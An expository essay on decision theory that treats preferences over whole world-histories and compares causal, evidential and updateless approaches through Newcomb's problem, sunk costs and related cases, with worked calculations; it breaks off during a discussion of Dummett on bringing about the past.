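# Preferences over whole world-histories and the possibility of non-causal choice

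## What it means to rank whole histories of the world

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, and in most examples it is a person. The central notion is preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) takes preferring A to B to mean judging A more desirable or more choiceworthy than B. The usual examples are preferences among holidays, bets or investment portfolios, but a person can also prefer one complete course of events, from the remotest past to the remotest future, to another. Philosophers call a complete course of events a possible world. "World-history", or "history" for short, means the same thing but emphasizes that the past is included.

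Ranking histories raises a difficulty, since an agent cannot affect most of what a history contains, or any of its past. Yet some decision theorists defend non-causal choice, in which a rational agent sometimes takes account of facts her act does not cause, such as a prediction made about it yesterday. Under causal decision theory (CDT), which rules this out, she judges an act by what it would bring about. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she judges it by how good a world she should expect given that she does it, so the prediction can matter. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she follows the plan that looked best before she learned the facts of her situation. On a deflationary view, an agent who cares about entire histories, including the past, already has a timeless kind of choice built into her preferences. Assessing these views requires knowing what it is to rank a history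 and how a ranking of histories becomes a ranking of acts.

### Worlds, acts and propositions

The modern theory used whole worlds as outcomes from early on. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something from what the person prefers. As Eells recounts in *Bayesian decision theories* (2016), Ramsey called the outcomes in his theory "possible worlds" and described them as "the different totalities of events between which our subject chooses". He built gambles from these outcomes, each giving the subject one world if some proposition is true and another if it is false. The subject's preferences among worlds and gambles reveal both degrees of belief and strengths of desire.

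On Eells's reading, Ramsey's worlds are maximally specific only about what the agent thinks is relevant to her happiness. A world need not specify the number of pebbles on a beach, for example, unless she cares about it. The phrase "between which our subject chooses" describes a way of measuring preference. Nobody can actually offer a person an entire course of events, but Ramsey's theory requires only that the subject would choose one over another if both were offered.

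Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory became the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, separated the things that Ramsey's worlds run together. He began with states, which are features of the world outside the agent's control, and outcomes, which are the good or bad things that happen to her. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, is the function that yields a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not. Preferences rank acts, and if they satisfy Savage's axioms they behave as though the agent were maximizing

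U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s),

where f is the act, u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome that f yields in state s, and P(s) is the probability of that state. The same P(s) appears whichever act the agent is considering. That is harmless for rain and umbrellas. It is less harmless for a smoker who sorts the states by how long she will live, because smoking bears on that.

Savage's scheme also becomes harder to apply as outcomes become more detailed. His theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including functions that no one could perform. Suppose that how much someone enjoys lemonade depends on the weather. The outcome then has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and the agent must have preferences about an act that delivers lemonade in hot weather in the state where it is cold. If outcomes are complete histories, each one includes the weather and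 everything else that Savage would put into the state, so almost every pairing of a state with a history is a contradiction.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a different theory, in which preferences are over propositions. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, so "it rains on Tuesday" is the set of all worlds in which it rains on Tuesday. Acts are the propositions that the agent can make true. Jeffrey (1974), in *Frameworks for preference*, defended this as the naturalistic position, in which the agent is part of nature and what she does is one of many things that make up how the world goes. The value of a proposition is an average of the values of the different ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given the proposition. An agent can therefore rank propositions she has no power over, such as those about last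 week's weather, on the same scale as her own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a possible weakness that the agent seems to view her own options from a third-person standpoint. People disagree about whether this standpoint is attractive or dangerous when applied to timeless choice.

Strictly speaking, the ranking that Jeffrey and Bolker use does not include single histories. Bolker's theorem requires that any proposition divide into finer ones, for instance by how some coin would land if someone tossed it, so there is always a more specific description. More recent writers usually start with single histories instead. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, assumes a value function v that gives every possible world a real number, and uses those numbers to define the value of an act. That starting point is more convenient here because it makes the ranking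 of histories explicit. An act is then the set of all histories in which the agent performs it.

### Caring about the route as well as the end

Many applications of decision theory rank only end states, such as whether the agent gets out of a maze, rather than whole histories. *Aggregating utility across time* (Schwarz 2024) uses chess to show what this leaves out. A player wants to win, but she plausibly also prefers some winning games to others, perhaps because a novel position came up at move 23 or because she surprised her opponent at move 38. If two such games end in the same checkmate, a player who ranks only end states must be indifferent between them, while one who ranks histories can prefer the more interesting game. Preferences over end states are thus a special case of preferences over histories, in which v depends only on the final state.

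Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, pointed out that preferences may also depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. The chess player may want to win by her own moves and care little about winning with a move that a friend whispered to her. A history includes who found the winning move, so v can assign different values to the two wins.

The value of a history need not be the sum of the values of its moments, either. Schwarz compares a short life whose single stage has utility 10 with a long, barely tolerable life of eleven stages with utility 1 each. By total utility, the long life is better, 11 to 10. But if 2 is subtracted from the utility of every stage, which is supposed to be a harmless change of scale, the short life is better, 8 to −11. Schwarz concludes that the utility of a sequence of stages should measure how much the agent prefers that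 whole sequence to others, without assuming that it can be broken down into utilities for the individual stages. Because preferences change, the ones that count are those the agent has when choosing.

So it isn't strange for v to depend on the past. At move 40, the player can still be glad that the surprise of move 38 happened. But her gladness doesn't help her choose move 41, because every continuation open to her contains the same move 38. The choice is less simple when the agent doesn't know what the past contained and her own act is evidence about it.

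### Newcomb's problem as a choice among four histories

The standard case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) brought into philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick imagined a chooser who has "enormous confidence" in a being's predictions of her choices, having never known it to be wrong about them. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version with exact numbers. A contestant in a game show faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She receives the opaque box either way and chooses whether to take the transparent box as well ("two-boxing") or leave it ("one-boxing"). Yesterday an oracle predicted her choice, and a mechanism put the million into the opaque box if the oracle predicted one-boxing and left the box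 empty if the oracle predicted two-boxing. The contestant is 99% confident that the prediction was correct, and would remain so on learning which option she takes. She knows that nothing she does now can affect what the oracle did yesterday.

If she cares only about money, and values each dollar equally, the histories she has to consider fall into four kinds.

| What happened yesterday | What the agent does today | Value v |
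|---|---|---|
| Oracle predicted one-boxing; opaque box is full | Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 |
| Oracle predicted one-boxing; opaque box is full | Takes only the opaque box | 1,000,000 |
| Oracle predicted two-boxing; opaque box is empty | Takes both boxes | 1,000 |
| Oracle predicted two-boxing; opaque box is empty | Takes only the opaque box | 0 |

Each row stands for an enormous number of histories, which differ in ways that don't matter to this contestant. The numbers reflect her preferences and are not fixed by the problem. Someone who took pleasure in oracles being right would assign different values to the same four rows, and the idea of a value function allows this.

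The ranking is complete and clear, but it does not yet tell her what to do. She cannot choose the best history, the one in the top row, where she takes both boxes and the opaque one is full. She can take both boxes and hope the opaque one is full, but whether she ends up in the first row or the third depends on what is already in it.

It is hard to say exactly why not. David Lewis proposed in 1981 that an agent's options are the most specific propositions that she can make true at will. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, found a problem with this definition. Suppose I can raise my hand at will, and suppose that Julius Caesar did cross the Rubicon. Then by raising my hand I make it true that I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and by keeping it down I make that conjunction false. The conjunction is more specific than "I raise my hand", so by Lewis's test it replaces the simple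 act as my option. In a quiz show where raising a hand means betting that Caesar crossed, the option would already include winning, so the bet would come out best however much I doubted that he crossed.

Schwarz repairs this by requiring that no option entail a proposition that the agent neither controls nor is certain of. This removes the top row of the table from the contestant's options, because that row entails that the opaque box is full. The remaining options are two-boxing and one-boxing, each of which covers two rows. Two-boxing is the set of histories worth 1,001,000 and 1,000, and one-boxing is the set worth 1,000,000 and 0.

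The constraint depends on the phrase "outside the agent's control", which a defender of non-causal choice may not interpret in the usual way. Schwarz considers a different test, on which a proposition can be an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by choosing it. The two tests agree for the 99% oracle, but they would disagree if the contestant knew the oracle to be infallible. By deciding to take one box, she could then become certain that it was full, although she still could not causally affect its contents. Part of the dispute over timeless choice therefore already arises in deciding what an agent's options are.

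She could still choose the act that contains the best history. This rule is usable and recommends two-boxing, but it is a bad rule because it ignores how likely that history is. Buying a lottery ticket also contains a splendid history, so by the same reasoning a person should put her savings into tickets whenever the jackpot is large enough. Jeffrey's framework requires only that the agent choose something that ranks highest among what she takes to be her options. To apply it, she needs a value for each act as a whole.

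### From the value of histories to the value of acts

The usual answer is to take a weighted average. Elga, who credits the philosopher James Joyce with the unifying idea, writes it as

U(A) = E(v, P_A) = Σ P_A(w) · v(w),

where the sum runs over histories w. Here v is the agent's value function, and P_A is the probability function she gets by starting from her actual probabilities P and supposing that she does A. The rule that leads from P to P_A is the supposition function. Elga asks very little of it: P_A must be a genuine probability function, and it must give A itself probability 1. The agent should choose an act for which U is highest.

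To suppose that the contestant does an act is to move all the probability from histories in which she does something else to histories in which she does the act. There is more than one way to do this. If she initially thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and the oracle is 99% accurate, her starting probabilities for the four kinds of history are in the second column below. The other columns show two ways of supposing that she takes only the opaque box.

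| History | Starting probability | Suppose one-boxing, by conditioning | Suppose one-boxing, keeping the odds on the box's contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, takes both | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, takes one | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Empty, takes both | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, takes one | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Conditioning, the supposition function of EDT, removes the two-boxing rows and scales up the rest, so the one-boxing rows keep their ratio of 99 to 1. The last column shows CDT's supposition function, which instead moves the probability of each two-boxing history to the one-boxing history with the same box contents. The box remains as likely to be full as empty, because supposing an act in CDT doesn't change the probability of anything the agent cannot causally influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities depend on the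 option, and in CDT this dependence is "causal rather than merely evidential".

If p is the probability that the opaque box is full on the supposition of one-boxing, and q is the same probability on the supposition of two-boxing, then one-boxing has value 1,000,000p and two-boxing has value 1,000,000q + 1,000. One-boxing is better exactly when p − q is greater than 0.001. For EDT the difference is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, and for CDT it is zero. The two theories can therefore give opposite advice even when they agree about every number in the value column and every probability the agent starts with.

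Kment also says that most decision theories use this formula and differ over which probability function belongs in it. The formula does not cover a causal theory whose way of supposing changes from one decision to the next, and Elga stated it to prove that no theory of this form can deliver two verdicts that causal decision theorists find attractive. But it does cover the main versions of CDT and EDT, which shows that preferences over whole histories are not specific to either theory and that a causal decision theorist can care about the past as much as anyone.

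### What the agent values, what she holds fixed, and what she evaluates

The formula also helps separate some questions that arguments about timeless choice tend to mix. One is what the agent values, which v specifies. She may care only about money, or about how a game went, or about whether someone's prediction of her was right. The deflationary idea about timeless choice is that a suitable v can produce the results that other theorists get by changing the rest of the formula.

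The supposition function, rather than v, determines what the agent holds fixed when she considers an act. Under CDT, she holds fixed her opinions about everything she can't causally influence. Under EDT, her opinion of the past changes with the act if the act is evidence about the past. Under timeless and functional decision theory (TDT and FDT), she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or somebody predicts it, so the oracle's prediction varies with her choice but yesterday's weather does not. All of these theories are compatible with the same v.

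So far A has stood for an act, something the agent can do now. It can instead stand for a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. Someone who will hear a forecast of rain or of sun, and can take an umbrella or leave it, has two acts but four policies: always take it, never take it, take it only on a forecast of rain, or take it only on a forecast of sun. Here it makes no difference whether she chooses the best policy before the forecast or the best act after it. It can make a difference when someone else's treatment of her depends on what she would do after an observation she may never make. UDT evaluates policies using the probabilities she had before observing anything, so it changes both the P and the A in the formula. Schwarz leans toward evaluating acts. On his view an agent should treat her own future choices as she would treat another person's, so every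 decision, even one in a long sequence, becomes a single choice of what to do now.

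## The causal view and preferences about the past

A causal decision theorist can accept any ranking of histories, including one that depends on what happened centuries ago. Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, called the agent's credences (her degrees of belief), values and options "neutral ground" between his theory and the non-causal theory he opposed. The theories disagree about when a preference between two histories gives the agent a reason to act. On Lewis's view, it does so only if she can cause the difference she cares about. The contestant in Newcomb's problem would much rather live in a history in which the oracle predicted one-boxing, but this gives her no reason to take one box, because nothing she does today affects the prediction.

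### What would happen if the agent did it

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with a question that a person can sensibly ask about each option in a major decision: what would happen if I did it? An answer has the form "if I were to do A, then O would happen". They call such a proposition a counterfactual, and logicians write it A □→ O. The agent is usually unsure which counterfactuals are true, so she gives them probabilities and values an act by

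U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · v(O),

where each outcome O is a set of histories that she values equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker had proposed the idea in a 1972 letter to Lewis. EDT uses the probability of O given A in the same place.

The formula gives causal advice only if the agent reads the counterfactuals without backtracking, which is reasoning backward from a choice to what must have come before it. Suppose that the oracle is perfect and that a contestant has taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that many people can hear either of these sentences as true: "if you had one-boxed, the oracle would have predicted it, so you would have got the million", and "if you had one-boxed, the oracle would still have predicted two-boxing, so you would have got nothing". The first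 sentence relies on backtracking, which causal decision theorists rule out because they hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence.

Lewis explained the same idea with a cat called Bruce. Lewis can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. Brushing might produce loud purring, stroking soft purring, and leaving him alone none, in which case Lewis controls the purring. Or Bruce might stay silent whatever Lewis did. Any of the three responses could follow each of the three acts, so there are 27 such patterns. Each is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of whether and how the agent's present actions influence each of the things he cares about. The whole pattern matters, because "if I leave Bruce alone, he doesn't purr" is true both when Lewis controls the purring and when he doesn't.

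Lewis also imagined a case with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In it, he is convinced that stroking Bruce, a cat, has no influence on purring, but that he only strokes Bruce when he is in a mood that makes Bruce purr softly by "emotional telepathy". He would then expect Bruce to purr whenever he stroked him. Yet he should not count the purring in favor of stroking, since the mood would have produced it anyway.

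Using K for a dependency hypothesis, Lewis valued an act by

U(A) = Σ P(K) · v(AK),

where v(AK) is the average value of the histories in which the agent does A and K is true, weighted by their probabilities. As in Savage's formula, the probabilities in front are the same for every act. But Lewis's formula doesn't go wrong for the smoker who sorts states by how long she will live. Her life span depends on whether she smokes, whereas the facts about what smoking would do to her life span don't.

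Gallow proves that the two formulas agree as long as there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no such fact. In his example, someone offers a $1 bet on a coin toss at a price of $100. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Both get probability zero, so the bet has a value of zero and seems harmless. Lewis avoided this result by letting a dependency hypothesis specify the chances that each act would give to each outcome.

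### Newcomb's problem with the contents of the box held fixed

Only two dependency hypotheses matter to the contestant, one for a full opaque box and one for an empty one. Let q be her credence that the million is there. Then, with the same four values as before,

U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000q

U(two-boxing) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 for every value of q. This is useful because q can change while she deliberates. As she inclines toward two-boxing, she gets evidence that the oracle predicted it, and q falls. One-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 991,000 at q = 0.99, and they are worth 10,000 and 11,000 at q = 0.01. Since the difference is always the same, she can settle on two-boxing without first working out what she is likely to do.

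The dominance argument reaches the same verdict without probabilities. Her choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box, and whatever is in it, she ends up $1,000 richer by taking both. The argument works only if her choice makes no difference to the contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He is wrong because studying affects whether he passes. The contestant's reasoning has the same form, but her choice doesn't affect what is in the box. The Encyclopedia adds that the argument holds even if the oracle is infallible, since someone who takes one box and is certain of a million would still have done better by taking both.

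Kment sets out a related argument that goes back to Nozick. If the contestant could see into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whether she saw a million or nothing. She already knows this, so it seems she should do now what she knows she would do with more information. However, Kment's own theory, which he designed for cases in which the past and the laws of nature determine what the agent does, requires him to restrict dominance.

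These arguments leave open why one-boxing attracts so many people. Lewis had a diagnosis. He imagined someone who can take or decline a small good and who may also suffer a great evil that is entirely outside her control. Some earlier condition, also outside her control, tends to produce both the evil and a decision to take the good. Taking the good is then bad news. If the good is worth g and the evil costs e, the non-causal theory recommends declining whenever

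P(evil | take) − P(evil | decline) > g/e.

In Newcomb's problem the evil is missing out on the million, and the two sides are 0.98 and 0.001. The left side could be much smaller, because a slight correlation is enough if the good is small enough compared with the evil. Lewis thought that ordinary medical cases could supply such a correlation. Someone who declines the good does nothing to prevent the evil and only shields herself from evidence of it. Lewis compared this to the behavior of an ostrich and called it an "irrational policy of managing the news".

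In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow makes the charge against EDT with a case that doesn't involve the extra $1,000. An agent chooses between two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which have the same contents. If a perfectly accurate predictor foresaw her taking Lefty, both contain $100, and if the predictor foresaw Righty, both contain $10. Under EDT, she should be willing to pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. Under CDT, she has no reason to prefer either. A friend who could see inside the boxes would think it absurd to pay for Lefty, whether each contained $100 or $10. Gallow's explanation is that the agent controls what it is rational for her to believe about the money and mistakes this for control over the money.

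Gallow thinks that any causalist should accept this diagnosis but admits that not everyone will. An evidentialist can reply that the agent, unlike a friend who has looked into the boxes, must choose with the information she has. The case shows that the two sides disagree even when the boxes differ only in what choosing them would indicate, so the disagreement isn't about greed or the size of the prize.

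### A promise to someone who has died

None of this prevents an agent from caring about the past. Suppose Ana promised her dying uncle that she would keep his orchard. She has no use for it, and selling it would bring her money she values at 5. She values keeping her word to him at 8. Her values for the possible histories are as follows.

| What happened at the bedside | Ana keeps the orchard | Ana sells the orchard |
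|---|---|---|
| She promised to keep it | 8 | 5 |
| She made no promise | 0 | 5 |

If she remembers the promise clearly, then according to CDT she should keep the orchard, since 8 is more than 5. Her uncle will never know, and nothing she does now affects what either of them said. In both histories open to her, he asked, she promised and he died. The histories differ in what comes afterward, and she prefers the one in which a promise and its fulfilment both occur. She causes that history to be the actual one by keeping the orchard.

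If her memory is hazy and she has credence r that she promised, keeping the orchard is worth 8r and selling it is worth 5, so she should keep it if r is above 0.625. The past matters to her decision much as tomorrow's weather matters to a decision about whether to pack an umbrella, as something she is uncertain of and can't control.

Suppose Ana also hopes that her uncle trusted her more than he trusted her brothers, and she thinks that people whose relatives trusted them tend to become the kind who keep orchards. Keeping the orchard would then be welcome evidence of his trust. Under CDT, this gives her no further reason to keep it, because her decision can't change whether he trusted her. Both of her wishes concern her dead uncle, but of the two, her decision affects only whether she keeps her promise to him.

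### Acting for the sake of past sacrifices

Ana may seem to be committing the sunk cost fallacy, which is letting an unrecoverable investment influence what one does next. For example, someone might go to a concert they no longer want to hear because they have paid for the ticket. In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past*, Kelly (2004) argued that such behavior can be rational. He opposed what he called the conventional wisdom, which *Redeeming sunk costs* (2020) summarizes as the claims that people often honor sunk costs and that doing so is irrational.

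Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example from Kelly in which other people have made significant sacrifices to achieve something valuable, and one might prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain. Suppose that several volunteers died while building a flood wall and that the survivors must decide whether to finish it. Finishing it would make it true that the volunteers died building a wall that went on to protect a town, rather than one that was abandoned. The deaths and the hours of work are the same either way, yet a survivor can reasonably care which history is the actual one.

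The preference is conditional. Given that people died for the wall, a survivor wants it built, but she needn't be glad that anyone died and might rank highest a history in which nobody had to. Representing this preference requires a value function over histories, as with the two chess games that end in the same checkmate, because the finished wall looks the same whether or not anyone died for it.

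Prindle Institute (2022) describes Kelly's point as the claim that present actions can change the meaning of past events without causally affecting them. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, applies a similar thought to a person's own failures, which later conduct might salvage. Within any one history, the past events themselves do not change. But whether the volunteers' work was in vain depends partly on what happens later, which the survivors' decision helps to determine.

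Prindle Institute also gives more ordinary reasons for honoring sunk costs. Someone who knows she tends to use what she has paid for can buy a ticket on Friday to make herself more likely to go out on Saturday, or show the ticket to a friend who doubts she will come. Here the past payment is useful because it affects later behavior. Kelly's reason is different, since the survivors might want to vindicate the dead even if doing so had no further effect on anyone.

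Kelly's reason is also narrower than it may seem. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) observes that Kelly is less concerned to defend honoring sunk costs than to defend some actions that people usually describe that way. Its example of the real fallacy is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown that he wouldn't justify his $5,000,000 salary. Playing a struggling hitter again doesn't make his salary money well spent. An agent has Kelly's kind of reason only if she wants something that her present act can still bring about, such as a finished wall.

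### Consequences that are not effects

Finishing the wall causes the river to stay out of the town. It does not seem to cause the volunteers' deaths to have been worthwhile, at least not in the same sense, because there is no process by which the wall could affect the earlier deaths. This may look like a problem for CDT, because if the theory counted only an act's effects, it would ignore much of what the survivors and Ana care about.

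Brian Hedden raised an objection of this kind in 2023, using a case where an agent wants to go for a walk before dinner. Going for the walk doesn't cause her to get what she wants, since the walk is what she wants. Gallow replies that Lewis's formula includes the value of the act itself. The term v(AK) covers everything in the histories where she does A and K is true, including A and whatever A and the past together make true. In Gallow's version of the case, the agent also wants cake rather than jello, the cook has already made the dessert, and she thinks cake and jello are equally likely. A walk followed by cake is worth 4, a walk followed by jello and staying home with cake are each worth 2, and staying home with jello is worth 0. Walking has value ½ · 4 + ½ · 2 = 3, and staying home has value ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1.

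Making a past prediction true is a consequence of this sort. Suppose that the contestant likes oracles to be right, and adds b to the value of any history in which this one was. One-boxing makes yesterday's prediction correct if the oracle predicted one-boxing, and two-boxing makes it correct if the oracle predicted two-boxing. Neither affects what the oracle predicted. Under CDT the values become

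U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000q + bq

U(two-boxing) = 1,000,000q + 1,000 + b(1 − q),

so one-boxing is better when b(2q − 1) is greater than 1,000. If b is 5,000, this happens when q is above 0.6. A causal decision theorist with these tastes who is fairly confident that the box is full should take only one box. She isn't trying to get the million. She already expects to have it, and she gives up $1,000 so that the oracle will have been right. Whether such tastes amount to a timeless kind of choice is a separate matter, since they belong to v and the rule for evaluating acts is still the causal one.

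CDT can also give no weight to an effect of an act. Gallow discusses a case in which the agent wants a window broken and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If she throws her own rock, it will deflect the other one and smash the window. Her throw will cause the breakage, and she will be to blame for it. But the window would have broken anyway, so CDT gives her no reason to throw. Gallow concludes that the "causal" in the theory's name refers to influence, meaning what depends on how one chooses, rather than to what one's act causes.

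### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known objection to the causal view is that its followers end up poor. With the 99% oracle, one-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers win $11,000. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?", which Lewis used as the title of a short paper (1981). He answered that the two-boxers had no millions to take when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Lewis quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that someone who is good at predicting behavior and richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. He preferred "pre-rewarded" to "rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrational act brings about the reward.

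Imagine 1,000 contestants of each kind and an oracle that gets exactly 99% of each group right.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people win $1,000,000 | 10 people win $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people win $1,001,000 | 990 people win $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among people with a full box, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people with an empty one. One-boxers are richer on average because far more of them had a full box. A causalist therefore thinks it unfair to judge the choices by the averages, just as it would be to judge two investors by their final wealth if one had started with a million dollars more. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe points out that Erica would be $1,000 richer if she had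 taken both, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose correctly.

Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* reverses the taunt with a case in which two-boxers end up richer than one-boxers. They take two boxes only because this is sure to give them $10 more today than taking one, but their choice also happens to bring them $1,000 the next day. Their wealth is no sign that they reasoned better, because the payments could just as easily have favored one-boxers. The case differs from Newcomb's problem in that the extra $1,000 played no part in these people's reasons, whereas Newcomb's contestant knows how the oracle's scheme works before she chooses. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* reports a version of the objection that relies on this knowledge, namely that one-boxing has a foreseeably better return. The causalist must answer that if the contestant is going to take both boxes, she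 can foresee that the opaque one is probably empty and that leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't fill it.

Lewis asked whether the moral about rewarded irrationality is common ground or another piece of two-boxers' doctrine, which one-boxers may consistently deny. It looks more like doctrine, because comparing people only with others whose boxes had the same contents holds the contents fixed, and one-boxers reject evaluating the choice that way. The reply is still a good defense, since it explains how two-boxers could be both rational and poor, but it gives someone who isn't already a causalist no new reason to take both boxes.

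Causal decision theorists can also grant that being a one-boxer is profitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a rational person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will prompt the oracle to predict one-boxing. This is ordinary causal reasoning about the future. Once the oracle has made the prediction, the disposition brings no further benefit, and on the causal view taking only one box costs the agent $1,000.

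## The evidential view of acts as sets of histories

Evidentialists evaluate an act without asking what it would bring about. Jeffrey's theory, in which acts are sets of histories, was the earliest full account of choice among histories to work this way. Jeffrey used a single formula for acts and for every other proposition:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

Des stands for desirability, p is any proposition, and the pᵢ are mutually exclusive ways in which p could be true, with none left out.

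The agent can divide p up however she likes without changing its desirability, because the desirability of each part is itself an average over the ways that part could be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, she can divide "it is raining" coarsely, by whether she goes to the beach, or finely, by how many millimeters fall per hour. If she divides p all the way down to single histories, Des(p) is an average of the values v assigns to those histories. Since an average can't fall outside the range of what it averages, no proposition is better or worse than every way it could be true.

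Desirability therefore depends on beliefs as well as tastes. As Schwarz notes in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, if someone prefers A to B and learns that A is more likely than B, then "A or B" becomes more desirable to her, though she likes A and B no more than before.

The formula shows why a student is wrong to think studying is pointless because she will either pass or fail. In the version in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead, while failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has had fun. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then has value 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has value 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6. Besides the values of the outcomes, the calculation uses only how likely she is to pass given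 each choice, and it doesn't mention causes.

In *Evidential Decision Theory*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed condenses the rule to "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Under this rule, an option matters for what it indicates, whether by causing it or by being a symptom of it.

Someone can value propositions as Jeffrey did without following his rule of choosing the most desirable act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* distinguishes a framework for describing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing, and notes that some causal theories, including Joyce's, fit inside Jeffrey's framework. But a causalist who uses the framework has to accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose an act she finds less desirable than another she could choose. This seems to count against causal decision theory, but causalists reply that desirability in Jeffrey's sense measures how welcome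 a piece of news would be, and that people should choose acts for their results.

Unless an agent's preferences are unbounded, her ranking of propositions can also fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more probable, provided that the desirabilities are adjusted to match. So it may be impossible to tell from her preferences alone whether she has an unusual belief about the past or an unusual desire about it.

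### How accurate the oracle has to be

For the contestant facing the 99% oracle, Jeffrey's formula gives each act a value equal to the average winnings of the people who choose it:

Des(one-boxing) = 0.99 · 1,000,000 + 0.01 · 0 = 990,000

Des(two-boxing) = 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000.

The oracle doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If a is the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever choice she makes, then one-boxing is worth 1,000,000a and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − a) + 1,000a, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a. One-boxing is better when 2,000,000a is greater than 1,001,000, which means a is above 0.5005. An evidentialist should be indifferent at exactly that accuracy and leave the $1,000 behind at any higher one.

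The threshold is low because the million is much larger than the sum in the transparent box. With $900,000 in the transparent box, the same calculation gives a threshold of 95%, so she should still take only one box if the oracle is 99% accurate.

When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, most philosophers knew Jeffrey's theory, and according to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a book by Eells, Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between that theory and the principle of dominance. Evidentialists don't have to reject dominance altogether. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that Ahmed accepts the principle only where the states are evidentially independent of the options, meaning that the choice is no evidence about which state is actual. The contents of the opaque box are not evidentially independent of the choice, but they are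 causally independent of it, which is all that causalists require. Weirich concludes that appealing to dominance can't settle the case for two-boxing, since the two sides already disagree about when the principle applies.

### Roads that were separate all along

Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, decision and causality*, drew from EDT a general picture of choice in which a deliberating agent should take herself to be choosing between worlds that differ over the past as well as the future, as if between "roads that were separate all along". He thinks it is misleading to imagine a decision, as people tend to, as a fork in a road with a single past and several futures. The pasts of these worlds differ in the unknown causes of her choice. These differences are usually microscopic and nobody cares about them, but they matter to someone who has bet on what the past was like.

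Causalists can agree that no history belongs to both one-boxing and two-boxing, but they compare each one-boxing history with the two-boxing history that has the same box contents. An evidentialist compares the whole set of one-boxing histories with the whole set of two-boxing ones. She doesn't see it as a problem that the box is full in most of the first set and empty in most of the second.

In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed argues for this view on the grounds that people are part of the world they act on. He writes that a person's decision-making is as open to outside influence as her digestion, and that no part of her can intervene in the world without being subject to it. If choices have causes, it is reasonable to treat a choice as evidence about them. But a causalist can accept this and still deny that such evidence is a reason to choose one way or the other.

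Choosing between histories that were always separate is also puzzling. The agent is already in one of them, so it may seem that she can only find out which.

### The chief who dances for a hunt that is over

The difference between bringing something about and finding it out is central to Dummett's (1964) *Bringing About the Past*, which asks whether it is absurd to do one thing so that another should already have happened. Dummett begins with a father who hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and who prays that his son was among them. The father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to change what happened, and this makes sense if God knew then that the prayer was coming.

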